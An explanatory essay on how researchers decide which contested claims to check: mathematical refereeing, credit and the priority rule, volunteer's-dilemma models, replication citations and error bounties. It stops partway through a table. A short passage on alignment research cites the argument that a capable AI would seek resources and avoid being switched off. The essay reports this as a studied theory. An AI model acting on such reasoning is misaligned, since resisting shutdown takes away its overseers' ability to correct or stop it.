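# How research communities decide which contested claims to check

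## What it means to vet a claim

Researchers make far more claims than their colleagues can check, and some claims get much more attention than others. Specialists usually grasp the strategy of a major new proof quickly and go straight to looking for hidden errors, according to *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word*, a Science News report on a proof that was an exception. Other proofs wait for decades. Frederick Almgren spent over ten years, in the 1970s and early 1980s, writing a 1,728-page proof about how smooth area-minimising surfaces must be, and it was published only in 2000. The mathematician Thomas Hales, wondering whether he could safely cite the result, wrote that he would feel very fortunate to get through the proof in a year. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) quotes him as an example of how much mathematicians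 must take on trust. Many papers have hardly any readers. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) quotes a journal editor who said, admitting some exaggeration, that refereeing gets each paper read "at least once, by one person".

A contested claim is a result or theory that its author asserts but that the relevant experts have not collectively accepted or refuted. Vetting it means examining it closely enough to reach a reasoned verdict on whether it is right. Engagement is a broader term for any serious use of time on a claim, including reading, teaching, extending or criticising it, whether or not a verdict follows. A seminar that spends a term on a new theory has engaged with it, even if nobody knows by the end whether the theory holds. Some claims also rest on a framework, a body of new definitions and methods that a reader must learn before judging the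 claim. Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c, depends on a framework he named inter-universal Teichmüller theory.

### How a successful proof usually goes

The checking of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went the way mathematicians hope it will. The theorem, which Pierre de Fermat asserted in the seventeenth century, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced his proof at the end of a lecture series in Cambridge in June 1993 and submitted the manuscript to a journal. Two of the referees spent all summer on it and emailed him questions daily. He answered nearly all of them easily, but then one of the two, Nick Katz, asked about a step that Wiles could not justify, and the problem turned out to be fundamental. Katz had missed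 it earlier when he attended a lecture course Wiles gave on the proof, as Greiffenhagen recounts from Simon Singh's history of the theorem.

The faulty step was meant to limit the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group. In September 1994 Wiles, working with his former student Richard Taylor, replaced that step by returning to an approach he had abandoned. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the repaired proof in two papers in 1995.

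Few claims get a summer of two experts' time, but the sequence in the Wiles case is typical: an announcement, a close reading, a question the author cannot answer, a repair, and only then general agreement.

### Refereeing, correctness, acceptance and interest

Passing peer review does not establish that a claim is true. A journal editor asks an expert, in mathematics usually just one, whether the journal should publish a paper, and correctness is only part of that question. The editors who answered Geist and colleagues rated the importance of a referee's tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 4.7 to judging novelty, 4.5 to checking correctness and 4.3 to judging interest. A journal may therefore reject a paper for reasons unrelated to whether its proof works. In the same set of interviews, one editor said that most rejected papers fail because they are not interesting enough (Greiffenhagen,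 2023, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*).

The leading mathematics journals decide whether a result is worth publishing before they have its proofs checked. Since the early 2000s their editors have first asked a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the result would merit publication, assuming that all the proofs are correct. One editor expected this to take between one and five minutes. Someone else, often a younger mathematician with more time, checks the proofs only if the opinion is favourable. Editors at some journals estimate that a paper that reaches this stage has an 80 to 90 per cent chance of acceptance; at others the chance is still below half.

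Mathematicians also choose which published proofs to read based on interest. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine successful research mathematicians, all of whom read published proofs for ideas they might use themselves. Six said they sometimes read to check whether a proof was correct, though some of them may have been thinking of refereeing. Two said they assume that a proof in a journal is probably right. Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) later surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, who likewise said they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them.

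Acceptance is different again, because it comes from a community rather than a single referee. In *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, Andersen (2021) describes mathematicians as accepting a purported proof only once a number of experts have checked it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that experts check in different ways, depending on what they know and prefer, so each further expert who finds no error makes a serious one less likely. The Clay Mathematics Institute is similarly cautious in awarding its million-dollar prizes for famous problems. It requires that a solution appear in a refereed journal, and then that at least two years pass and the solution win general acceptance.

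Mathematicians differ in what they require before accepting a proof. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, asked 243 of them, most of them professors, when they treat a theorem as valid in their daily work. Respondents agreed most strongly that they do so when they have verified the proof step by step themselves. They agreed moderately that they do so when they have checked part of it or know that enough colleagues have checked it, and least when it has appeared in a refereed journal. A minority rejected every ground except their own step-by-step check. Full professors relied on journals less than postdoctoral researchers did. This weak reliance on journals seems to conflict with Mejía-Ramos and Weber's survey, in which 72 per cent agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it. But more than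 half of the people in that survey had never refereed a paper, and Dreher and Heinze suspect that people with experience of refereeing trust it less.

Mathematicians have some reason to check published results. In 1935 Maurice Lecat catalogued about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described a doctoral student who was presenting a nearly finished thesis at the blackboard when the supervisor saw that the result could not be true. The student's own calculations were correct, but they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

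### Five outcomes

A contested claim can end up accepted, refuted, repaired, unresolved or ignored. A claim is accepted when the relevant experts are willing to build on it. It is refuted when someone finds an error in it that nobody can fix, or shows that its conclusion is false.

Refuting a proof is easy to confuse with refuting the theorem. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found a flaw in the proof in 1890, which left the theorem open, but it turned out to be true. Similarly, one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew a paper from a leading journal after finding a serious mistake in the page proofs, and two years later another mathematician proved the same result.

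Repair covers cases like Wiles's, where the first version fails and a later one succeeds. Others can do some of this work. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, was a detailed sketch when he posted it, and other mathematicians worked hard to make it rigorous, according to a mathematician writing in The Conversation.

A claim is unresolved when serious readers have tried to settle it and could not. This happens even in mathematics, and even when the claim doesn't rely on an exotic framework. One interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that neither of them believed, and they still had not found a mistake. Publication doesn't necessarily end such a dispute. A refereed journal published Mochizuki's papers in 2021, and mathematicians still disagree about them.

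An ignored claim is one that nobody with the relevant knowledge has examined. This differs from rejection, because the reasons for leaving a paper alone mostly have little to do with whether it is right. The paper may be too long, interest nobody, or be written in terms that no one else uses. A referee who scans a paper for a significant new idea and does not see one is unlikely to read much further, according to the account in The Conversation, and an impenetrable paper by an unknown author may not be read at all. People can reasonably bet against such a paper, but they base that bet on their opinion of similar papers rather than on anything they have found in this one.

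Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a claim has been ignored or is unresolved. An editor told Greiffenhagen about asking several experts for quick opinions on a paper and getting no replies. The editor later learned at a party that the specialists knew the paper and doubted it, but had not found a mistake and so had nothing to write.

### What mathematical referees do

Greiffenhagen conducted the largest study of what referees do with a proof. He interviewed 87 journal editors, nearly all in pure mathematics, and 8 people from publishers, and collected about 100 full referee reports. The sample leans towards the better journals. The editors said a typical report takes eight to ten hours, though one had spent six weeks doing nothing else. They mostly ask for only one report, because refereeing takes so much work that a second would waste effort.

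Many of these mathematicians said that they do not read line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, skip steps they could carry out themselves, and slow down where they cannot see how the author could have proceeded. One said he would open a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, because he had thought about the problem before and knew where the difficulty had to be. Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and found it excellent, but admitted to simply believing the second part because it was very plausible. Referees also carefully check anything that looks too strong for the methods used. Line Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen summarises, similarly found that referees typically do not check every detail, but compare results with what they already know and look closely at what surprises them.

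What this reading turns up is seldom an outright error. Far more often the referee reaches a step that he or she cannot follow, and reports a gap. A gap may be harmless, since mathematicians leave out routine steps on purpose and a proof with every step written in would be unreadable. It may also be where the mistake is. The author then tries to supply the missing argument, usually with success, though filling one gap sometimes opens another. (Computer checking with a language such as Lean allows no such omissions, which is why turning an ordinary proof into a form that a computer can check takes so much work.)

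It is harder to say how many referees check every step. Geist and colleagues wrote to 27 editors of mathematics journals in 2009 and got 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered the question about checking, six wanted the referee to check all proofs in detail and five wanted only some checked. One of the six added that, to be reasonable, he was happy to find a referee who checked only some. Asked what share of referees check correctness well, the editors gave an average estimate of 52.3 per cent. The average was 61.3 per cent at top journals and 42.5 per cent at middling ones. These answers are the preferences and guesses of a few editors. Mejía-Ramos and Weber asked 54 mathematicians how they referee and, in Greiffenhagen's summary, found that they differed in whether they check every detail and whether they trust certain authors.

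All of this evidence also relies on mathematicians' accounts of themselves, which may not match how they read. In the same survey, 92 per cent agreed that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. But when Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked the eye movements of ten mathematicians, each reading a research paper they had chosen, none reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time, which was the study's test for skimming. This result does not overturn the interviews. The ten were reading to write a short summary, not to referee, and no session lasted much more than an hour, so a mathematician might consider the whole session a skim. Still, it is a reason to treat detailed accounts of how referees read with some caution. The broader finding that many referees leave steps unchecked is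 more reliable, because editors report it too and few referees would invent something that reflects badly on them.

Referees can read selectively and still reach consistent verdicts. Geist and colleagues measured agreement between referees on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78, while two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13. The mathematics score comes from a single conference with 76 papers, and it measures agreement about whether to accept a paper, which is not quite the same as agreement about whether the paper is right.

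### Alignment research and its outlets

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to work out in advance how more capable systems might fail to do so. Much of their work is experimental and uses existing models, but some is theoretical. An alignment theory may be an account of how advanced systems will reason or behave, or a proposal for making them behave as intended. One well-known example is the argument that a sufficiently capable system would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. Such theories can include theorems, but they generally rest on assumptions about systems that do not yet exist, so a checker has to judge the assumptions as well as the reasoning.

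Many of these theories never go through journal review. Researchers post them on public forums, chiefly LessWrong and the more specialised AI Alignment Forum, where readers vote and comment, or release them as preprints, papers made public before any journal has reviewed them. AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish their own reports, as do independent institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Other work goes to computer science conferences, which do use referees, but on a tight schedule. In theoretical computer science, by Geist and colleagues' account, conference referees typically have three or four weeks, and it is acceptable for them to report that they did not check the details. On a forum, nobody has the job of checking the details. Commenters can argue about a post at length and still be unable to say whether its central claim is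 right.

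## What a checker gains: credit for new results and for checking old ones

Researchers who check somebody else's claim have less time for their own research. The editor in Greiffenhagen's study who spent six weeks on a single report must have given up a considerable amount of it. In return, a checker may get some credit, meaning the recognition, jobs, grants and prizes that a community gives for a contribution. But most credit goes to people who report something new, and referees can hardly claim any because they normally work anonymously.

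### The priority rule

By custom, researchers credit a finding to whoever reports it first. The sociologist Robert Merton made this priority rule a subject of study in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). He noticed that bystanders with nothing to gain often joined quarrels over who had been first, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus, and concluded that vanity could not fully explain these quarrels. Scientists expect originality of one another and reward it with recognition, which is almost the only thing a discoverer keeps once a discovery is public.

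In an earlier essay, *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), Merton had listed organized scepticism among the norms of science. Under this norm, scientists should withhold judgement on a claim, whoever made it, until they have examined it by logical and empirical standards. The norm applies to all scientists, so no particular scientist has to do the examining, and the priority rule gives them little reason to volunteer.

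Philosophers nevertheless saw many merits in the rule. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), asked how a community should divide its members among rival methods of solving one problem. In his model, a method's chance of success grows with the number of people working on it, but each extra person adds less. The community does best when moving anyone to another method would not raise the overall chance of success. But if every researcher picks the most promising method, they all pick the same one.

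Suppose ten researchers face two methods, at most one of which can work. The better method has a 60 per cent chance of success with all ten working on it and 58 per cent with nine, while the other has a 20 per cent chance with one. Moving one researcher to the other method raises the community's chance of success from 60 to 78 per cent. A researcher who only wants to back the likelier method will stay, but one who wants credit will move, because a 20 per cent chance of all the credit is worth more than a tenth share in a 60 per cent chance. Kitcher concluded that researchers who want credit can divide the labour better than those who care only about the truth, although not necessarily perfectly.

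In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens tries to explain why the rule gives runners-up little or nothing, however close they came. He treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among research programmes, and argues that society gains little from the second discovery of the same thing. If two independent programmes have 60 and 30 per cent chances of success, a scheme that rewarded every success would reward them in the ratio 60 to 30. But the weaker programme adds something only when it succeeds and the stronger one fails, which happens 12 per cent of the time. Under the priority rule, if each is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, their chances of getting credit are 51 and 21 per cent. The priority rule therefore draws more people to the stronger programme than rewarding every success would, as it should.

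### Does the rule underpay checking?

Strevens's defence of the priority rule depends on a second success being worth very little. Felipe Romero objected, in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), that this is true only if people can trust the first report. Where many first reports are wrong, a second team that gets the same result gives the community a reason to believe it, yet the rule gives that team almost no credit. Romero pointed to large projects in which scientists repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same results. He did not dispute that the rule spreads researchers over new problems, but he argued that Kitcher and Strevens had counted that benefit while assuming that replication was unnecessary.

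Remco Heesen made a related argument about authors in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (2018). Careful work takes longer, so a researcher who wants credit will trade some care for speed. This can hurt everyone else. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful researcher publishes one result a year with a 95 per cent chance of holding up, and a hasty one publishes two, each with a 70 per cent chance. Even if false results earn nothing, the hasty researcher gets credit for 1.4 sound results a year on average, and the careful one for 0.95. But if each false result does as much harm as a sound one does good, because other people waste time building on it, the careful researcher's net contribution is 0.9 a year and the hasty one's is 0.8. Credit favours haste because an author seldom gets negative credit for a paper, even when it does its readers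 more harm than good.

Researchers who have tried to correct published work tend to agree that it brings little reward. In The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026), a group of scientists describe challenging a *Nature* paper on deforestation caused by rubber plantations. Their correction appeared almost two years later, by which time the paper had 98 citations. These scientists have a stake in their own corrections, but machine-learning researchers report similar experiences. *Position* (2025), by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, describes one who found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned rival. He said publicly that the community would not value a paper about this, and he never wrote it up outside Twitter. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes, because there is little peer-reviewed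 evidence on what happens to critiques.

Defenders of the priority rule can fairly reply that it covers refutations too. The first person to show that a famous result is wrong has discovered something, and can become well known for it. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 paper by Agarwal and others, who re-examined more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error. They found that many of the reported improvements were not improvements, and their paper won a conference award. Defenders can add that important results get tested anyway when other people build on them, and that errors in papers nobody uses do little harm, so paying to check everything would be wasteful.

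Checkers can earn credit for spectacular refutations of prominent work, but they earn much less for an ordinary check, which finds nothing seriously wrong. If one claim in twenty contains a fatal error, a checker has to check twenty claims, on average, for each refutation. The other nineteen checks let colleagues rely on the results, but nobody becomes famous for them. In mathematics, even finding a gap may bring the checker little credit, because the author usually repairs it and keeps the theorem. Nick Katz asked the question that exposed the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem is still credited to Wiles.

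### Checking as a volunteer's dilemma

A low reward matters more because the benefits of a check don't stay with the checker. Once one competent person has established that a proof works or fails, every specialist can use the verdict. Economists call something that everyone can enjoy, whether or not they helped provide it, a public good. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a simple version of the problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

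Suppose that each of N specialists gains U if at least one of them checks a claim and nothing otherwise, and that each checker gives up K, which is less than U. The arrangement is stable if one specialist checks and the others rely on that person, but they may have no way of agreeing who it should be. The alternative is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone checks with the same probability and nobody could do better by behaving differently.

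Call the probability that any one specialist declines to check q. Someone who checks is certain to get U − K. Someone who declines gets U unless all the other N − 1 specialists decline as well, which happens with probability q^(N−1). People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them:

U − K = U(1 − q^(N−1))

Cancelling U from both sides and then dividing by U gives q^(N−1) = K/U, so q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N decline and nobody checks is q^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

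If the burden of checking is half of what each person would gain from it, K/U is 0.5. With two specialists, each declines half the time, and the chance that nobody checks is 0.25. With ten, each declines about 93 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody checks is about 0.46. This chance keeps rising as the group grows, because each person has more reason to expect that somebody else will check, but it never exceeds 0.5.

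The burden of checking has a larger effect than the size of the group. If K/U falls to 0.1, the chance that all ten specialists decline is only about 0.08. AI may already be reducing that burden in some fields. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested automated checkers on research papers that evaluate public policies. The best model found 99 per cent of the known errors in a set of papers with one error each, and the lowest price of finding half of the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year. Somebody still has to confirm what the software finds and raise it with the authors.

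Real groups also seem to do better than the model predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game in a laboratory in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, which contradicts it. The model explains why a large audience doesn't guarantee that someone will check a claim, but it is unreliable for estimating how many claims go unchecked.

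It also leaves out any credit that only the checker receives. If every checker gets credit worth C, the net burden of checking falls from K to K − C. With ten specialists and K at half of U, credit worth 0.3 of U lowers the chance that nobody checks from 0.46 to about 0.17. Once C exceeds K, everybody has reason to check. The priority rule makes such credit harder to arrange, because a second person who finds the same mistake gets little credit, and someone who finds no mistake may get none.

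Journals avoid the dilemma when an editor asks one named person to referee a paper. It returns when that person does a poor job, or when a paper is already in print and no editor is looking for someone to check it. Specialists also differ more than they do in the model. Some can check a claim with little effort because they know the methods, and some badly need the answer because their own work depends on it. They can also wait to see whether anyone else will go first, so a standoff is likely to cause a long delay.

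### Citations after a failed replication

A check could still be useful without rewarding the checker if the community withdrew credit from claims that failed. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested something close to this. They took 80 papers from three projects that had repeated experiments published in leading psychology and economics journals and in *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Half of the 80 papers failed this test. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then compared how often other authors had cited each paper by the end of 2019.

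Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated. (The article's phrase "153 times less" sounds like a ratio, but the figure is a difference.) The gap was about 16 citations a year, which is large given that the psychology journals in the sample averaged three to six citations per paper per year. The gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read a sample of later papers that cited the failed results, and only 12 per cent of those citations acknowledged the failure.

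Ignorance doesn't seem to explain why papers that failed to replicate were cited more. Before the experiments were repeated, experts bet on which ones would replicate, and their bets were fairly accurate. The papers they bet against were also cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and referees accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, but they say their data cannot test that explanation.

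The 153-citation gap is less secure than the finding that a paper loses few citations after a failed replication. The gap comes from 80 papers and was largest among the *Nature* and *Science* papers, of which there were only 21. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared citations with the size of the repeated effect instead of with pass or fail, the relationship was only marginally significant. The second finding has independent support. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel followed 98 psychology articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent compared with a successful one, a drop he could not distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication.

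All of this concerns experiments, where a failed repeat is only evidence against a result, and the original researchers can reasonably contest it. Any competent reader can see an error in a proof, so one might expect mathematicians to correct their record faster.

### Repairing the foundations of symplectic geometry

In symplectic geometry, a disputed proof went without a thorough public examination for sixteen years. The field grew out of classical mechanics and studies spaces in which each point represents both where something is and how it is moving. One of its first big problems was a conjecture by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold about fixed points, which are points that return to where they started when the whole space flows according to equations like those of mechanics. The survey *Lagrangian Floer theory, from geometry to algebra and back again* (2025) gives a version of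 the conjecture in which the number of fixed points is at least the sum of certain numbers that describe the shape of the space, provided that none of the fixed points is degenerate. That sum is two for the surface of a sphere and four for the surface of a doughnut.

Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono announced a complete proof in 1996. They used Andreas Floer's method, which replaces the fixed points with the places where two very complicated spaces intersect. The method works only if the intersections are clean. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017) compares this to counting where a curve crosses the horizontal axis. If the curve runs along the axis for a stretch, it meets the axis at infinitely many points and the count is useless. Mathematicians normally fix this by nudging the curve slightly. In Arnold's general problem no single nudge works, so Fukaya and Ono had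 to divide the space into regions, nudge each one separately and make the nudges fit together. To do this, they introduced new objects called Kuranishi structures.

Few people could follow the paper. The field was new and its members had trained in different parts of mathematics, so a step that was obvious to one could be unclear to another. Helmut Hofer, who has spent years on an alternative method, told Quanta Magazine that many people heard that others were struggling and decided, "If they have difficulties, I don't even want to try." Fukaya gave talks and wrote explanatory papers, but says none of it worked.

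Most symplectic geometers moved to special cases they could handle without Kuranishi structures. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Columbia University, calls this a collective action problem. Any one person could sensibly avoid the hard technical questions, but it was bad for the subject if 90 per cent of its members did. By the late 2000s they had solved most of the problems they could this way, and more geometers began to need an answer about the foundations, which raised U in Diekmann's model.

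The people who finally did the checking had their own reasons. In a 2009 lecture in Berkeley, Katrin Wehrheim challenged the field to face errors in its basic techniques. Dusa McDuff, a prominent geometer, was in the audience. Her 1999 survey had relied on a similar method by Gang Liu and Gang Tian, and she told Quanta Magazine she had "a bad conscience" about it. She and Wehrheim contacted Fukaya in 2012 and argued through the details with him and his collaborators in an online group. Fukaya says he was very happy to get the objections because they were the first serious mathematical reaction to the work.

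McDuff and Wehrheim accepted the general approach but found important errors in how the paper carried it out. Fukaya maintained that nothing was missing and that the paper contained a normal amount of detail. Abouzaid sides with the critics on this point and describes the error as a gap in a definition. Fukaya and his collaborators later posted more than 400 pages of further explanation, four times the length of the original paper, which makes it hard to believe that the original was detailed enough for its readers.

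The argument over credit was more bitter. Fukaya said that McDuff and Wehrheim's papers contained no significant new ideas and differed from earlier work only on "a minor technicality". Hofer thought they deserved more credit than that, because they understood how all the parts worked together and so could tell where other problems would arise. McDuff compared herself to a whistleblower. She said that people ignore you if you are polite about an error and, if you are blunt, get angry with you instead of with whoever made it. Fukaya said he found it hard to recommend the area to his students because it was dangerous.

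By 2017 mathematicians regarded the problems as fixed. Fukaya's group had its expanded account, Hofer's alternative was nearly complete, and John Pardon, then a young mathematician at Princeton, had built a third method on McDuff and Wehrheim's work. The 2025 survey still credits the first fully general proof to Fukaya and Ono and to Liu and Tian, the two pairs who announced first. It refers to Pardon's paper, and to one by Wehrheim and Benjamin Filippenko, as "more modern treatments". This is defensible, since the original approach turned out to be broadly right, but it leaves credit for the theorem with the first two pairs even though others spent years making it secure.

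McDuff and Wehrheim got published papers and a good deal of respect for their work. But McDuff was already well established when she began, and a younger mathematician would have had more to lose. Abouzaid thinks two or three rounds of good referee reports would have made the 1996 paper impeccable.

### Paying people to find mistakes

Money might encourage checking if credit doesn't. People have occasionally tried this for a single dispute, as with a million-dollar prize for refuting Mochizuki's theory, and funders have commissioned outside reviews of AI alignment work. The psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues are trying a more systematic approach through the University of Bern's *ERROR* project. It pays people to find errors in influential scientific papers, starting with psychology, just as software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find faults in their programs. The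 project has 250,000 Swiss francs to spend between February 2024 and January 2028.

A reviewer gets up to 1,000 francs for examining a paper along with its data and code, and a bonus for any errors, up to 2,500 francs for the most serious, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. Because the base fee doesn't depend on finding errors, the project also pays for checks that find none, which the priority rule leaves unrewarded. Authors are paid too if they agree to the examination, and get more if their paper holds up well.

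The scheme depends on the authors' agreement, because often only they can supply the data and code. Elson acknowledged in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that many highly cited papers would go unexamined as a result. Authors who expect reviewers to find errors are presumably the least likely to agree, so any error rate the project reports may be too low. The University of Bern, describing the project, says that people who look for errors have little to gain and much to lose. The reviewers' fee of 1,000 francs may not change that.

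By July 2025, according to *The ERROR project*, the team had published four complete reviews, one of which found a major error that affected a core conclusion. Elson hoped for about 100 reviews over four years. At the pace of the first seventeen months, the team would complete about eleven, though new projects do start slowly. In *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk abstract, Elson, Hussey and colleagues still planned to estimate the ratio of benefits to costs.

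Schaeffer and colleagues want to reward critics with something machine-learning researchers already compete for, which is publication at the big annual conferences. One of these, NeurIPS, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. The conferences generally have no procedure for attaching a correction to a paper once they have accepted it. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that they set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own referees and standards, and link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises. A critic would then get a publication of the same standing as the original author's. At present a critique can earn much less credit than its target. One peer-reviewed critique in the online journal *Distill* had 2 per cent as many citations as the well-known paper it criticised.

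Schaeffer and colleagues also note that a track for refutations might attract nit-picking and personal attacks, and that refutations can be mistaken. One group announced that a method for making image classifiers harder to fool did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues would require critiques to address substantial points in influential papers, and would give the original authors a part in the review. This protects the authors, but it also gives the people with the most to lose some influence over whether the criticism appears.

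NeurIPS, one of the conferences that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, published their proposal in its 2025 track for position papers. For 2026 the organisers adopted something narrower by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has invited people to repeat published results since 2018, an official track of the conference. In their announcement, *MLRC 2026*, they concede that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such studies, and promise to value a careful failure to reproduce a result as highly as a confirmation.

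The new track gives critics less than Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, which describes the arrangement as an experiment, requires that a study first be accepted by a separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its authors then present it at the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, but it does not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. Reproducibility must also be the study's central focus, so the track suits someone who has rerun an experiment and got a different answer but is a poor fit for someone who accepts the numbers and disputes what they mean, or who has found a bad assumption in a proof.

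## The cost of learning a framework before knowing whether it works

Fees and conference tracks give checkers more to gain, but they don't shorten the reading. A referee in a familiar field already knows the definitions and methods, so the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's editors described can go to checking the argument. Readers of a new framework may first have to spend months or years learning ideas that are of little use unless the theory works, and they often can't tell whether it works until they have learned them.

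### Deciding what to pursue

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated choices like this as a branch of economics. He complained that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood" while verifying each one is very costly. His *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (1879) contains a mathematical model of how to choose among research projects. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, considers it perhaps the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce used the example of measurement, where each improvement in precision after the initial expenses costs more and is worth less than the one before. Investigators should therefore divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each project brings the same benefit.

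Learning a new framework can take most of the effort needed to check it. In a later text, *Economy of Research*, Peirce gave a reason to sometimes make that effort anyway, which is that knowledge is worth more when it saves trouble in getting other knowledge. A framework that works may help its readers with many problems besides the one it was built for.

Another philosopher, Larry Laudan, distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, which takes evidence, while pursuing it means thinking it worth working on, for example by making it more precise or testing its consequences. Duerr and Fischer (2025) stress in *Rationally warranted promise* that people can do this without believing the theory. Checking a contested claim is a kind of pursuit that may end in acceptance. Mathematicians who decline to read a proof have decided not to pursue it,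 but they may still think it is probably right.

Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, proposed a rule for choosing which published experiments to repeat. They define replication value as the value of knowing for certain whether a claim is true, multiplied by the present uncertainty, which runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (as likely to be false as true). If certainty is worth 10 and the uncertainty is 0.6, a replication that removed all doubt would raise the claim's value from 4 to 10, a gain of 6. A researcher should then weigh this possible gain against the resources the study would need, including working hours and any expertise the team would have to acquire. Because careful assessment is slow, they suggest using a formula to make a shortlist and examining only the studies on it.

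Researchers rarely mention cost when they explain why they chose to replicate a particular study. Isager reviewed 85 replication reports, 68 of which gave a reason for the choice. Of those 68, 52 mentioned the value of the topic and 51 mentioned uncertainty, but only four mentioned low cost or feasibility. The sample included only completed replications, so studies that were too expensive to repeat are missing from it.

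Isager and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot use their rule to decide whether to replicate an old study or do a new one. The rule also measures usefulness to science as a whole, so it assigns the same uncertainty to a claim with a 10 per cent chance of being right as to one with a 90 per cent chance. A mathematician deciding whether to spend two years on a framework will not find those two claims equally attractive.

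### A threshold for reading

A simple model, invented purely as an illustration, can include the comparison with new research. It measures everything in months of the checker's ordinary research. The opportunity cost of reading, which is the value of the research the checker would otherwise have done, is then just the time the reading takes. Let p be the chance that the claim is right, B the checker's gain from working through it if it is right, r the credit for refuting it if it is wrong, and t the time needed to reach a verdict. Reading pays if

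pB + (1 − p)r > t

As long as B is larger than r, this means that p must be above a threshold:

p* = (t − r)/(B − r)

Suppose that B is 30 months and r is 6.

| Months needed to reach a verdict (t) | Chance of being right above which reading pays (p*) |
|---|---|
| 2 | any chance |
| 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 1 |

A proof that takes two months to read is worth reading however likely it is to be wrong, because even a refutation is worth more than two months of work. Duerr and Fischer describe real projects that are worthwhile whatever the result. Before 2012, for example, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. The decision to read a 24-month proof does depend on its chances, because the checker loses 18 months if it is wrong and gains only 6 if it is right.

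Two mathematicians can therefore agree on how likely a proof is to be right and still reasonably differ on whether to read it. If both put the chance at 60 per cent, the one who needs 12 months to check the proof should read it, but the one who needs 24 should not.

### Testing before reading in full

Suppose that a claim takes 24 months to check and has only a 30 per cent chance of being right. Reading the whole proof brings an average return of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.2 months, which is a loss of 10.8 months. But the checker may be able to start with a smaller test, such as checking a special case or the step where earlier attempts failed. Suppose this test takes three months, catches 90 per cent of false claims and passes every true one. A refutation at this stage still earns the full credit of 6 months, and the checker reads the whole proof only if the claim passes.

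| Outcome | Probability | Gain or loss after the test | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, passes, read in full | 0.30 | 30 − 24 = 6 | 1.80 |
| Wrong, caught by the test | 0.63 | 6 | 3.78 |
| Wrong, passes, refuted by the full reading | 0.07 | 6 − 24 = −18 | −1.26 |

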